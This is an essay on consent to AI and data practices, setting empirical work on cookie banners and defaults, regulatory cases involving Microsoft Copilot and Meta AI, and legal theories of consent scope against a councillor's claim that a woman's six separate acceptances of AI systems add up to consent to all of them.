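Researchers have used cookie banners to test how much the design of a request affects the answer. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a browser, often so that advertisers can follow its user from site to site. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on a German website, varying the banners shown to more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner at the lower left of the screen. More accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow it by category or company. Designs that nudged visitors towards acceptance also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that if a site preselected nothing, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies.

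*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading banner suppliers. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from European law. The researchers then showed eight common banner designs to 40 participants. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample is too small for much confidence in the exact figures, but the direction of the effects matches that in the much larger German study.

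Some of the people whose answers changed may not have cared about tracking. They may have pressed whichever button was nearer, and their consent could still be valid. But if a firm moves a button and an extra fifth of all visitors accept, it has learned nothing new about what those visitors want, and it can't tell the indifferent ones from those who gave up looking for "reject".

Regulators have since tried to make refusal easier. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, an Austrian news article, Austria's data protection authority requires that refusing be as easy as accepting, without extra layers of menus. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) describes similar rules in California, which require "symmetry in choice" and don't count agreement obtained through manipulative design as consent.

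The European Commission proposed a bigger change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. People would have recorded their choice about tracking once, for example in their browser, and websites would have had to respect it. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"; Dachwitz, 2026) described this as the only proposal in the package meant chiefly to make life easier for users, and reported in June 2026 that, after intensive lobbying, the member states wanted to remove it.

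The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, confirms that the position drops the browser proposal entirely. The Council would instead let websites use cookies without asking for more purposes, such as measuring audiences or keeping a device secure. Users could refuse everything else with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months, rather than the six the Commission had wanted. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, which thought three months was enough, voted against the position along with Austria and Estonia. None of this is law yet. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has a position, which the same article expects in February 2027. Kill the Cookie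 Banner!'s *Take Action!* page is urging members of the Parliament to restore the browser setting.

The Commission's version would have come closer to what Richards and Hartzog recommend, because it replaced hundreds of hurried answers with one that a person might think about. The Council's version reduces the number of banners mainly by no longer requiring consent for some purposes. This gives users less control, but at least companies would not claim that users had agreed to audience measurement.

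### Solove's murky consent

Solove would keep consent but reduce its power. Like Levinson and Pozen, he thinks consent varies by degrees. He places most agreements about personal data between full consent and none, a range he calls "murky consent". He thinks murky consent should give a firm only a weak licence to use the data. The person could revoke the licence, it would cover only a limited purpose and period, and a regulator or court could declare it invalid at any time.

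A firm relying on murky consent would owe four duties. It would have to use stricter methods of obtaining consent for greater risks. An opt-out might be enough for something trivial, but a serious risk would require an opt-in and a warning that slows the person down. The firm would also have to respect people's reasonable expectations, so a line in a privacy notice could not authorise a surprising use, such as training an AI on customers' data. Under a duty of loyalty, it would have to put people's interests before its own. Finally, consent would be invalid if it created an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society. Solove compares this to a supermarket, where people may choose unhealthy food but cannot consent to buying tainted food.

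Under these duties, the email assistant could sort Irene's mail, but it could not hide a refund notice because a shop had paid for that. The insurer could hardly rely on the ninth page of its form to let software make final decisions about her treatment, because a customer would not reasonably expect that. This protection could weaken over time, because Solove ties reasonable expectations to common social norms and practices, and AI providers are changing those practices. If every insurer hands claims to software, customers will come to expect it, and a use that once surprised them will fall within the licence.

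The duties also provide most of the protection, since a firm could treat Irene loyally, safely and much as she expected without ever asking her. Consent adds a chance to refuse and a right to leave. These are worth having, but they are much less than the councillor claims for her six acceptances. Solove acknowledges that murky consent lacks the "magic" that Hurd described.

### Free passes, burdens and paternalism

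Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, objects to relying on such consent at all, however well a firm designs the screen. She argues that clicking "I agree" gives platforms a free pass for profiling and targeted advertising, which the law could instead regulate directly. In her view, consent changes what is morally permitted only under fair background conditions. The matter must be one that consent can change, the consent must not significantly harm third parties, and no objectionable imbalance of power may shape the choice. She thinks the platform economy lacks these conditions.

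Her condition about third parties draws attention to people other than Irene. The email assistant reads letters from Irene's friends, who accepted nothing, and when the rent triage ranks one applicant higher, it ranks others lower. The condition about power is harder to apply, because almost every customer deals with a much stronger firm, and nobody thinks this invalidates an ordinary purchase such as a toaster. Applying it therefore requires deciding which imbalances are objectionable. An employer's control over shifts is a better candidate than a software company's size.

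Bietti also argues that asking for consent is itself harmful because it makes users responsible for outcomes that no one could reasonably have chosen. Ella Corren's *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* (2023) similarly treats consent as a burden that firms shift onto individuals. The insurer could have checked its claims system for unfairness. Instead, Irene was supposed to find the mention of the system, work out what it meant and switch insurers. When she complains, the councillor can hold her responsible for the result.

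Elvy has more faith in consent than Solove or Bietti. She replies to Solove that contract law can help tell good consent from bad, and she draws on *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), in which a federal court in New York set out four questions about online terms. Did the website make clear to the user that she was binding herself to more than an offer of a service? Were the details readily available? Did the design of the button obscure their importance? Did the firm draw her attention to terms that would change the rights she otherwise had? Elvy would adapt these questions to privacy policies, so that a person could count as having consented to some provisions but not others. Under this approach, Irene's insurer would probably fail the last question, while the agent's maker could have valid consent for the shopping but not for much of the rest.

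Elvy also disagrees with Solove's plan to require stronger forms of consent only as the risk rises. She thinks consent should be meaningful at every level of risk, and she rightly criticizes Solove for not saying how to tell high risks from low ones. But requiring meaningful consent for everything would again burden people with too many requests, the problem that defeats the European model, so Solove seems right to save people's attention for the choices that could hurt them. Both agree that consent alone cannot protect consumers.

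Calling people's choices fictional risks paternalism, and Solove takes that risk seriously. Some people are happy to trade their data for discounts or free services, and if the law overrode every hasty or badly informed choice, it would leave people few choices. Solove quotes Kim's warning that human limitations should not become an excuse for taking decisions away from people. Irene may be delighted with her purchasing agent, and a regulator who removed it because she had not read the terms would show her little respect. The worry has much less force for the scheduler and the rent triage, where Irene never had a choice to override, so discounting her tick takes nothing away from her.

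### Uses that nobody can specify

The GDPR requires a firm to say what it will use personal data for, which assumes that the firm knows. Generative AI strains this assumption. In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin argue that a person can consent to the use of her data for training a model, but cannot meaningfully consent to the many outputs the model may later produce from it, or to how far others will spread them. They call this a "consent gap".

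Some scholars identify three problems with consent to AI training on personal data. The scope problem is that the possible outputs are too many and varied to list when asking for consent. The temporality problem is that a person agrees at one moment, but the uses keep developing long afterwards. The autonomy trap is that a choice meant to give people control over their data can leave them with less control over how others represent them. Suppose a woman lets a company train a speech model on recordings of her voice. When she agrees, neither she nor the company can say which sentences the model will later speak in a voice close to hers, or who will hear them.

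Even careful reading would not remove this kind of ignorance, and the same problem arises with a general-purpose assistant whose maker keeps adding functions. An honest request for consent would have to admit that the firm does not know what the system will do in four years, and agreeing to that is closer to making a bet than to consenting to any particular use.

European governments may partly avoid the problem by requiring consent less often. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the Council was heading towards what campaigners call a blanket permission for AI training. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the agreed text more mildly, as clarifying the legal grounds for using personal data and adding safeguards for sensitive data. Whichever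 description is fairer, a firm that trains on people's data under a legal ground other than consent cannot also claim that they agreed to it.

### How much a weak consent permits

The second premise fails as a general claim, but it holds for some modest permissions. Irene's consent to the purchasing agent was poorly informed at the start, but she can see what it buys, its budget limits her losses, and she can cancel it at any time. If she watches it for a year and keeps it, her experience makes up for some of what she did not read. Murky consent seems good enough for an arrangement like that.

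The right to cancel protects Irene less as the stakes rise, because withdrawing consent generally works only for the future. She can leave her insurer after its software refuses to pay for an operation, but that will not get her the operation. Nor can withdrawing consent undo the year in which no official read her rent application. These decisions belong near the surgical end of Kim's sliding scale, yet Irene had less freedom when she accepted them than when she installed the purchasing agent. The agent could also move up the scale without asking her. If an update lets it take out credit in her name, her click from the second year, which was barely adequate consent for buying detergent, will be far too weak.

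## What leaving a default in place shows

Irene at least clicked to accept her purchasing agent. Her email assistant was switched on by default, and the councillor counts it among her six agreements only because she never switched it off. The first premise treats a click and an untouched default alike. They differ because clicking is an act at a particular moment, even if Irene was thinking about her shifts at the time, whereas she may have done nothing at all to leave a default in place.

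### Silence in contract law

In contract law, silence does not usually count as acceptance. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wrote to his nephew offering to buy a horse and said he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew wanted to sell and told his auctioneer to keep the horse out of a coming sale, but he never answered the letter. The auctioneer sold the horse by mistake, and the uncle sued him. The court held that the horse had never become the uncle's, because the nephew had not communicated his acceptance. Without this rule, anyone could send a stranger an offer and bind them to it unless they replied.

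Consumer law applies the same idea to goods that nobody ordered. American federal law lets people who receive unordered merchandise by post keep it as a gift. Under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, which also covers digital content, a consumer's silence after an unsolicited supply does not count as consent.

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) lists three main exceptions to this rule. Silence can be acceptance if a person takes the benefit of services that she had a reasonable chance to reject, and had reason to know that the provider expected payment. It can also be acceptance if the other side has said that silence will count as acceptance and she intends it to. The third exception applies if earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect her to say so when she does not want something. In *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), a supplier had several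 times sent eel skins to a whip maker, which had taken and paid for them. The whip maker then kept another batch for months without saying anything, and a Massachusetts court held that it had to pay.

None of these exceptions fits the email assistant well. The assistant is free, and Irene may not have known that she could reject it. Nobody told her that silence would count as acceptance, and she and the provider had no habit of treating it that way. The bank did tell her that continued use would count as acceptance, but under the second exception that is not enough unless she also meant to accept. The bank's better argument is that using an account is conduct, not silence.

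### The pre-ticked box in *Planet49*

In 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery with two tick boxes on the entry page. Entrants had to tick the first, which let sponsors send them advertising. The second was already ticked and let an analytics firm place cookies that tracked their browsing unless they unticked it. A federation of consumer organisations sued, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether leaving the second box ticked counted as valid consent.

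The Court answered in October 2019 that it did not. It reasoned that nobody can establish objectively whether a user who leaves a pre-ticked box unchanged has consented, because she may not have read the text beside the box or even noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough either, because consent has to be specific and she pressed the button to enter. The Court reached the same result under the older data protection rules, which were in force in 2013, and under the GDPR, which replaced them in 2018.

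The Court did not assume that entrants objected to the cookies. Some may have read every word and been content. The Court's difficulty was that a firm cannot tell these people from the rest, and the councillor has the same difficulty with Irene's untouched switch.

### Why people stay with defaults

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), gave three reasons why defaults affect what people end up with. First, changing a default takes effort. Second, people may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. Third, people use the default as a reference point, judging the alternatives by what they would gain or lose, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A user who already has an AI assistant thinks about the convenience she would lose by switching it off, but if she didn't have one, she might think first about handing over her letters.

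These causes have different implications for consent. If a user keeps the default because changing it takes effort, her inaction shows at most that any objection she had was too weak to outweigh that effort. A user who takes the default as advice is trusting the firm. This can be a real choice if she knows she has a choice, though the firm may have chosen the setting for its own benefit. Consent is hardest to infer from behaviour when the default acts as a reference point, because it can lead a user to sincerely want a feature that she would have declined just as sincerely if it had come switched off.

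Johnson and Goldstein tested how defaults affect organ donation by asking 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. Another imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% said yes. The opt-out rule came much closer than the opt-in rule to what people chose without a default, but the first two groups' answers alone could not have shown this.

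National records show still wider gaps. In Germany, where people had to opt in, about 12% were registered as willing donors, while in neighbouring Austria, where they had to opt out, more than 99% counted as donors. The two populations are unlikely to differ that much in their views on organ donation. The Netherlands wrote to more than 12 million people asking them to register, but this had little effect on the share who counted as donors. Actual donation rates differ far less than rates of recorded consent, partly because hospitals in many opt-out countries still ask the family. The doctors and relatives who must act on the record evidently do not treat a failure to opt out as proof of what the dead person wanted.

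The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in 1998. Employees could still leave the plan or change their contributions. Participation was 86% among those hired under the new rule, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before it. About three in five of the new participants also kept both the default contribution, 3% of pay, and the default fund, which held low-risk, low-return assets. Hardly anyone hired earlier had chosen that combination. From the company's records alone, it would have looked like the savings plan that new employees liked best.

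Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with more than 73,000 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise acceptance from 50% to 75%. The effect varied widely. It was stronger for consumer choices and weaker for environmental ones, and in a few studies the default made no difference or reduced uptake.

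That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias in a larger collection of experiments on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. They estimated an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43.

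The correction doesn't isolate defaults, and publication bias seems unlikely to explain a jump of 37 percentage points in one company's payroll records. The fairest reading is that some defaults have huge effects and many have modest ones. The councillor's argument would be stronger if the sceptics were right that defaults hardly affect behaviour, because an untouched setting would then be much better evidence of what people wanted. But he would need to know how strong the effect was for this particular setting, and he can't learn that from a count of the people who left it alone.

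### The same users, two opposite verdicts

Suppose an email provider adds an AI feature. Of its users, 30% want it, 20% object to it and 50% have no view. Changing the setting is a small nuisance, so only half of the users with a view change it when the default goes against them. Users with no view leave the setting alone.

| Users | Share of all users | Have the feature if it starts on | Have the feature if it starts off |
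|---|---|---|---|
| Want it | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Object to it | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Have no view | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 90% | 15% |

Users' preferences can be the same whether the feature starts on or off, yet the provider can claim in the first case that 90% chose to keep it, and a critic can claim in the second that 85% turned it down. Of the 90% who kept it, only a third wanted the feature, and one in nine objected to it.

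In general, let *w* be the share of users who want a feature, *o* the share who object, and *a* the share of those with a view who act on it. Retention is 1 − *ao* if the feature is on by default, and uptake is *aw* if it is off. The gap is 1 − *a*(*w* + *o*), which is 75 percentage points here. It disappears only if every user has a view and acts on it.

A retention rate can't measure consent, however many users it covers, because a firm can't work out from that rate alone how many users objected. Retention would be 90% if one user in ten objected and all of them found the switch, but also if half objected and only one in five of those found it. Trying both defaults on random groups of users would help, but it would still give only two equations for three unknowns. To learn what users think, the firm would have to ask them, and accept "I don't mind" as an answer.

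### The plan missing from Microsoft's emails

An Australian lawsuit concerns a default of this kind that came with a price increase. In October 2025, the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft over how it had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The annual price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan. According to the regulator, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

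Subscribers could also choose a Classic plan, which kept the old features at the old price without Copilot. The two emails and the blog post that announced the change to existing subscribers did not mention this plan. Subscribers found it only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

The regulator's example is a subscriber who bought the Personal plan in April 2024 and switched on automatic renewal. In January 2025 she received an email about the new AI features and the new price. A second email, in April, warned that Microsoft would charge her 159 dollars unless she cancelled, and a few days later it did. Her only active choice was to turn on renewal when the plan cost 109 dollars and did not include Copilot. If she disliked Copilot but needed Word for work, doing nothing was the sensible response to what she had been told. Someone who wanted Copilot would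 also have let the plan renew, so her renewal shows only that she preferred Word with Copilot to losing Word.

Microsoft soon apologised. Maruccia reports in *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users* that the company wrote to Australian subscribers that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It offered to refund the difference to those who switched. This offer also had a default, since anyone who ignored the email kept Copilot. The number of refunds would therefore understate how many subscribers would have preferred the cheaper plan.

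Microsoft has nonetheless contested the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out its defence. Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post left out the Classic plan, but argues that delivering innovations as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model", so Copilot was a further step in a product that subscribers already expected to change. It describes the Classic plan as a temporary "retention offer" that would receive no further AI updates and would eventually end, and says that a cancellation page is the natural place for such an offer. It also points out that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a blog post and a support article in January 2025 did mention the Classic plans.

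The subscription argument has some force, because people who pay for software by the year expect it to change, and few would want an email about each new feature. But a reader who has been offered two choices has little reason to search a support site for another. Maddocks thinks the argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot but does not answer the complaint about what Microsoft left out, and it expects the company to find its case difficult. The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote in July 2026. The CMA, the United Kingdom's competition regulator, has since opened an investigation into the same change there, but has not concluded whether Microsoft broke the law.

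A firm that uses its least unwelcome option as a "retention offer" shows it only to people who are already leaving, so mild objectors never see it. In the terms of the example above, this makes *a* small, which will make the firm's retention rate look good.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In March 2025, Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. The Italian competition authority described the result that July in its decision opening case A576 (AGCM, 2025). A coloured circle appeared on users' screens, and the search bar showed the prompt "Ask Meta AI". Users had done nothing to add these features, and it did not appear possible to remove either one, whereas Microsoft 365 subscribers could remove Copilot. The authority estimated that WhatsApp had about 37 million users in Italy.

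The case concerned whether Meta was using its dominance in messaging to push into the AI assistant market, but the competition authority's reasoning also bears on consent. It noted that millions of WhatsApp users had almost instantly become potential users of Meta AI, and suspected Meta of "imposing" the second service on people who had chosen only the first. Where nobody can remove a feature, *a* is zero and retention is 100% whatever people think. Use would be better evidence of consent, because somebody who asks Meta AI for a recipe has at least done something, though her question hardly shows that she agreed to have the circle there.

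The authority never decided whether pre-installing the assistant was unlawful. In November 2025 it widened the case to cover new terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms, as announced in AGCM's *Meta AI* (2025). In April 2026 the European Commission extended its own investigation to Italy, which took away the authority's power to apply EU competition law to the same conduct. According to Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026), the authority closed its case in June for this reason and did not clear Meta on the merits.

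The European Commission has concentrated on Meta's rivals. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes an order of 9 June that requires Meta to readmit other companies' assistants free of charge while the investigation continues. Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said the order would preserve people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them". The order will let an Italian user talk to a competing chatbot in WhatsApp, but it does not require Meta to let her remove the Meta AI circle.

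### A training switch set to "On"

Defaults also determine what happens to the things people tell a chatbot. The Italian authority could not work out whether Meta trained its models on users' exchanges with Meta AI. The opening message in WhatsApp said Meta did not use them to improve the service, but Meta's policies led to a form for objecting to that use. The authority concluded that Meta apparently did train on the exchanges unless the user objected. A user who believed the opening message would have had no reason to look for the form.

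Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was more open when it made a similar change. In August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train models on the new and resumed chats of consumers who allowed it, and would keep those users' data for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had a deadline to accept the new terms and make their choice, and could change the setting later. In *Anthropic users face a new choice* (2025), Connie Loizos of TechCrunch described the pop-up that presented the terms. It had a prominent "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a switch for training that was already set to "On".

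This was a better request than Irene received for her email assistant, because users got a notice and could refuse with one tap. Some no doubt read the notice and were happy to help. But a person who pressed "Accept" just to get back to her conversation also left the switch on, just as the entrants in the German lottery left the box ticked. She did press the button, but that doesn't show what she thought about the switch. Turning it off later has limited effect, since that cannot remove her chats from a model already trained on them.

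### What can be said for defaults

It is reasonable for firms to set defaults, because some starting point is usually unavoidable, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). Every switch in Irene's email settings is either on or off when she opens the account, and "off" is a default too. If her provider had shipped its spam filter switched off, many customers would have lost money to fraudsters, and nobody would say that they had consented to the fraud. Whether a setting starts on or off, the number of people who leave it alone is a poor measure of consent or refusal. Rules that keep risky features off until somebody asks for them may still be wise, but they would need to be justified by the risk.

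Forcing a choice every time would add to the requests that people already skip, and many defaults save them trouble and serve them well. Automatic enrolment gave many of the employees whom Madrian and Shea studied a pension they might otherwise have put off for years. A default may be justified because it is good for people or because most of them would choose it if asked, and neither justification requires claiming that they did choose it.

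When an opt-out is easy and well known, leaving the default in place is some evidence that a user doesn't object. Suppose the imaginary email feature were so easy to switch off that everyone who objected did so, and retention fell from 90% to 80%. The provider could fairly say that no more than a fifth of its users objected. But if it had shipped the feature turned off, with an equally easy switch, only 30% would have turned it on. The 50-point gap between 80% and 30% consists of people with no view. A firm may reasonably take comfort from their not objecting when the feature sorts newsletters, but they haven't agreed to anything either.

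Sometimes, though, inaction is agreement. Suppose Irene tells her greengrocer to leave the same box of vegetables on her step every Friday unless she texts him by Thursday. She knows he will take silence as a yes. Texting takes a few seconds, and she can skip a week without losing anything else she needs. When she thinks of it on Wednesday and decides not to text, she agrees to that week's box as clearly as she would by signing for it. Simmons sets comparable conditions for silence to count as consent in politics.

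The arrangement works partly because Irene set it up herself, so the greengrocer has good reason to think she knows what her silence means. Her email provider could come fairly close to this by asking her once, in a message about nothing else, whether she wants to keep the assistant, and treating her silence as a yes only if she had opened the message and could refuse with a single tap. It would still have to guess whether she had read it. Even if she had, and was content, she would have agreed only to let software sort her mail and draft replies, which is all the assistant did in its first year.

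## Whether many small acceptances add up to consent to the whole

Suppose Irene had validly agreed to each of her six systems. Her complaint at the council meeting was about something larger, that machines run her life, and nobody had ever asked her about that. The councillor's third premise, that agreements to the parts add up to agreement to the whole, needs the general principle that whoever consents to A and consents to B also consents to A and B together. If C(A) stands for "she consents to A", the principle is that C(A) and C(B) imply C(A and B). Applying it five times turns six separate consents into a single consent to all six systems together.

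### Where adding up fails

A man with angina agrees to take nitroglycerin for his chest pain. A year later another doctor, who has not seen his notes, offers him sildenafil (Viagra), and he agrees to that too. He could reasonably take either drug alone, but together they can lower his blood pressure dangerously. Although he agreed to each drug, he never agreed to the risk of combining them.

The same thing can happen with information. A woman tells one website her sex and date of birth, and tells another her ZIP code. Neither site can work out who she is. But the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code together singled out 87% of Americans, though a later estimate was 63%. If the two sites pool their records, they can probably identify her, even though she agreed only to two disclosures that each left her anonymous.

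A defender of the principle could reply that each doctor had permission for what he did, so nobody has wronged the patient. This reply works in some cases. If a woman lets two neighbours take a short cut across her lawn, both may cross it, because the two crossings have no combined effect beyond their separate ones. But the two drugs together threaten the patient in a way that neither does alone, so he can agree to each without agreeing to the combination. A doctor who knew about both prescriptions could not defend himself by showing that the patient had consented to each one.

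The principle is therefore safe to rely on when the parts do not interact. When they interact, the person needs to know about the other parts, and roughly what they do together, before she accepts the last one. For example, a patient can agree to an operation and its anaesthetic as a pair if her surgeon explains them together. The person also needs to be able to withdraw, since people often discover an interaction only after it has begun.

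Irene's systems interact. In March of the sixth year, the scheduler cuts her hours. The bank's adviser lowers her overdraft limit because her wage is smaller. The purchasing agent places its usual order, which takes her account over the new limit, and the bank charges her a fee. The city's triage system emails her a request for a recent payslip, but the email assistant files the message with her newsletters. Her rent application drops down the list because the payslip is missing. Each system has done its ordinary job, and none of the five providers could have warned her about the sequence, because none of them knew which other systems she used.

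Withdrawing also looks easier than it is when she considers each system alone. She can switch off the email assistant in a minute, but she can only escape the scheduler by leaving her job. Her wages would then disappear from the bank adviser's data, and she would need the city's help more than before. How hard it is to leave one system depends on the others, so an acceptance that was easy to reverse in the fourth year may be very hard to reverse in the sixth.

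### The larger thing she never agreed to

Whether Irene consented to the whole depends partly on the scope of her consent. Neil Manson's *The Scope of Consent* explains how consent covers more than a person has in mind but still has limits. Someone who lends a friend her camera has permitted him to take photographs without knowing which ones he will take, but she has not permitted his brother to borrow it or the friend to borrow her car. Manson compares this to asking a shopkeeper for five red apples, which lets him choose which red apples to bring but rules out green ones. Similarly, people who give samples to a medical research bank can permit studies that nobody has thought of yet without permitting the bank to sell their data or give it to the police or insurers.

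On Manson's account, these limits are set by the background of rights, which determines what others may not do without asking, and by the person's intention to make an exception for certain acts by certain people. A patient who lets a nurse take blood also permits the use of a syringe made in Scotland, even if she never thinks about where it was made, because the nurse needs her permission to puncture her skin but not to use Scottish equipment as such.

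The councillor can use part of this. Irene did not have to foresee every detail of her email assistant, and when the provider switches it to a newer model, that may matter no more than where the syringe was made. But if the assistant starts sending replies in her name without showing them to her, it needs her permission, as anybody would, and her agreement to drafts does not cover this.

The six systems together are harder to judge because no single party controls everything they cover. If one company proposed to control Irene's post, shopping, credit, working hours, medical cover and chance of help with the rent, it would clearly have to ask her first. The councillor claims that she has already agreed to something this large because she accepted several sets of terms that each covered only part of it.

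He might say that she should have stated her limits. People often negotiate scope, as when the owner of the camera asks how long her friend wants it and he settles for five days. On Hurd's view, consent is a state of mind, so limits that a person keeps to herself still count. Manson explains that philosophers who require outward behaviour think an unusual restriction counts only if the person declares it. But their view, as he presents it, concerns someone who could easily have spoken up, and Irene's tick boxes had nowhere to write "drafts only". Her assumption was also not unusual. Manson suggests that people ought to signal when they depart from what everyone takes for granted, and in this case it was the provider who departed from it.

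In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) distinguish two ways apparent consent can fail. The person's agreement to the act may be defective, for example because somebody threatened her. Or she may have validly agreed to one act, after which a different act took place. If you let visitors in to inspect your windows, and they return in the middle of the night and walk in without knocking, your original consent was valid but didn't cover the second visit.

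Tilton and Ichikawa write mainly about deception in sex, but they also discuss an example from Tom Dougherty, a philosopher of consent. He imagines that he hates chihuahuas and that a friend, Aisha, asks to keep her dog at his house, telling him it is a Great Dane when it is a chihuahua. Dougherty concludes that the lie made his agreement invalid, because the truth would have been a "dealbreaker" for him. Tilton and Ichikawa hold that he validly agreed to a Great Dane and never agreed to a chihuahua. They support this view partly by imagining, in another case, that the deceiver relents. Applied to the dog, the argument is that if Aisha had fetched a Great Dane instead, she could have kept it at his house without wronging him, so his agreement must have had some force.

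On their view, the wrong does not require deception. If one person sincerely agrees to another's condition but later changes his mind and breaks it without telling her, the act is as much outside her consent as if he had lied from the start. This matters for Irene because probably nobody lied to her. Her email provider may have honestly intended to offer a tool that sorted mail, but that honesty in the first year does not extend her agreement to what the tool does in the sixth.

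The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. A clearer notice or more time to think can improve a defective agreement, but neither can turn an agreement about shift rotas into one about six systems acting on one another. Even if Irene had read all six documents with a lawyer, she would have found only descriptions of the individual services, not how the systems would act on one another. The usual reproach that she should have read the terms therefore doesn't apply here.

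This account's weakness is its reliance on convention. Few people spell out everything they are agreeing to, and Tilton and Ichikawa think social conventions fill in the rest. They accept that bad conventions do this as effectively as good ones, and that people with unusual wishes have to state them. As with Solove's appeal to reasonable expectations, a click may therefore come to cover more as AI providers change what people are used to. Tilton and Ichikawa add that a convention can be unsettled, and that many people can be mistaken about what it is. There is probably no settled convention yet about how far an AI service may change under one acceptance. It is harder still to imagine a convention that merges agreements with six unconnected organisations into a seventh, unwritten one.

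Hodges (2020), in the MIT dissertation *Consent and Concepts*, offers another reason to doubt that small acceptances add up to consent to the whole. He argues that people consent to an option as opposed to certain alternatives, much as they prefer one thing to another. In his example, a doctor offers John, a cancer patient, radiation or nothing, and John agrees to radiation. Later he learns that surgery would have worked as well with far less pain. Hodges thinks John consented to radiation rather than no treatment, but not to radiation rather than surgery. A critic could explain the case without this theory by saying that John consented without enough information.

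Applied to Irene, it reveals a gap in the councillor's record. She accepted the scheduler rather than be unable to see her shifts, and the purchasing agent rather than keep ordering detergent herself. She never chose between having all six systems and having none, or between having all six and having only the two she liked. Her separate choices do not show what she would have chosen, because the alternatives were different each time.

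### When new agreements join old ones

Irene accepted new agreements over time, and some of those she had already accepted changed. Contract lawyers have thought about both.

Orly Lobel (2021), in *Boilerplate Collusion*, argues that a contract is more than the sum of its clauses, and that a set of related contracts can do more harm than the total each would do alone. Her main example is the employment contract. One clause bars a departing employee from joining a competitor. Others bar her from dealing with her old customers, recruiting former colleagues or disclosing a long list of "confidential" matters. A court might find each clause reasonable, but each removes an option that the others leave her.

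Lobel illustrates the effect with six hypothetical clauses that each restrict an employee's freedom by 10% and together restrict it by nearly 100%. Simple addition would give 60%. If each clause independently removed a tenth of whatever freedom was left, the employee would lose 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The rest of the loss has to come from the way the clauses work together.

Judges already weigh clauses together, though Lobel thinks they do so by instinct and without a consistent method. In *Campbell Soup Co. v. Wentz* (1948), Campbell tried to make a farmer deliver his carrots at the agreed price after the market price roughly tripled. The contract let Campbell refuse carrots in some circumstances but forbade the farmer to sell them elsewhere without its permission. A federal appeals court did not call the contract illegal but declined to help Campbell because "the sum total of its provisions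 drives too hard a bargain". Courts also add up several small breaches when they decide whether a party has seriously broken a contract. When they decide whether terms are unconscionable, they require less unfairness in the terms if the process was very unfair, and vice versa.

This only partly supports Irene. *Campbell Soup* concerned one contract drafted by one company, and a court is unlikely to weigh her insurer's terms together with her email provider's. When Lobel writes about sets of contracts, she mostly means the combined effect of many people signing the same clause, whereas Irene's six contracts all bind one person. Lobel cites research that found lower wages across industries where clauses against joining competitors are common, even among workers who had not signed one.

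Still, in all these examples, judges consider clauses together to assess how heavily a contract burdens the person who accepted it. They do not infer from the combination that she agreed to something no clause contains. The councillor wants to make that inference, and there is no precedent for it in contract law.

### When one agreement changes

Many online contracts contain a modification clause, which says that the firm may change its terms, and often the service too, whenever it likes. The clause usually adds that anyone who keeps using the service accepts the change. A user can then face new obligations, or a quite different product, based on a click from years before.

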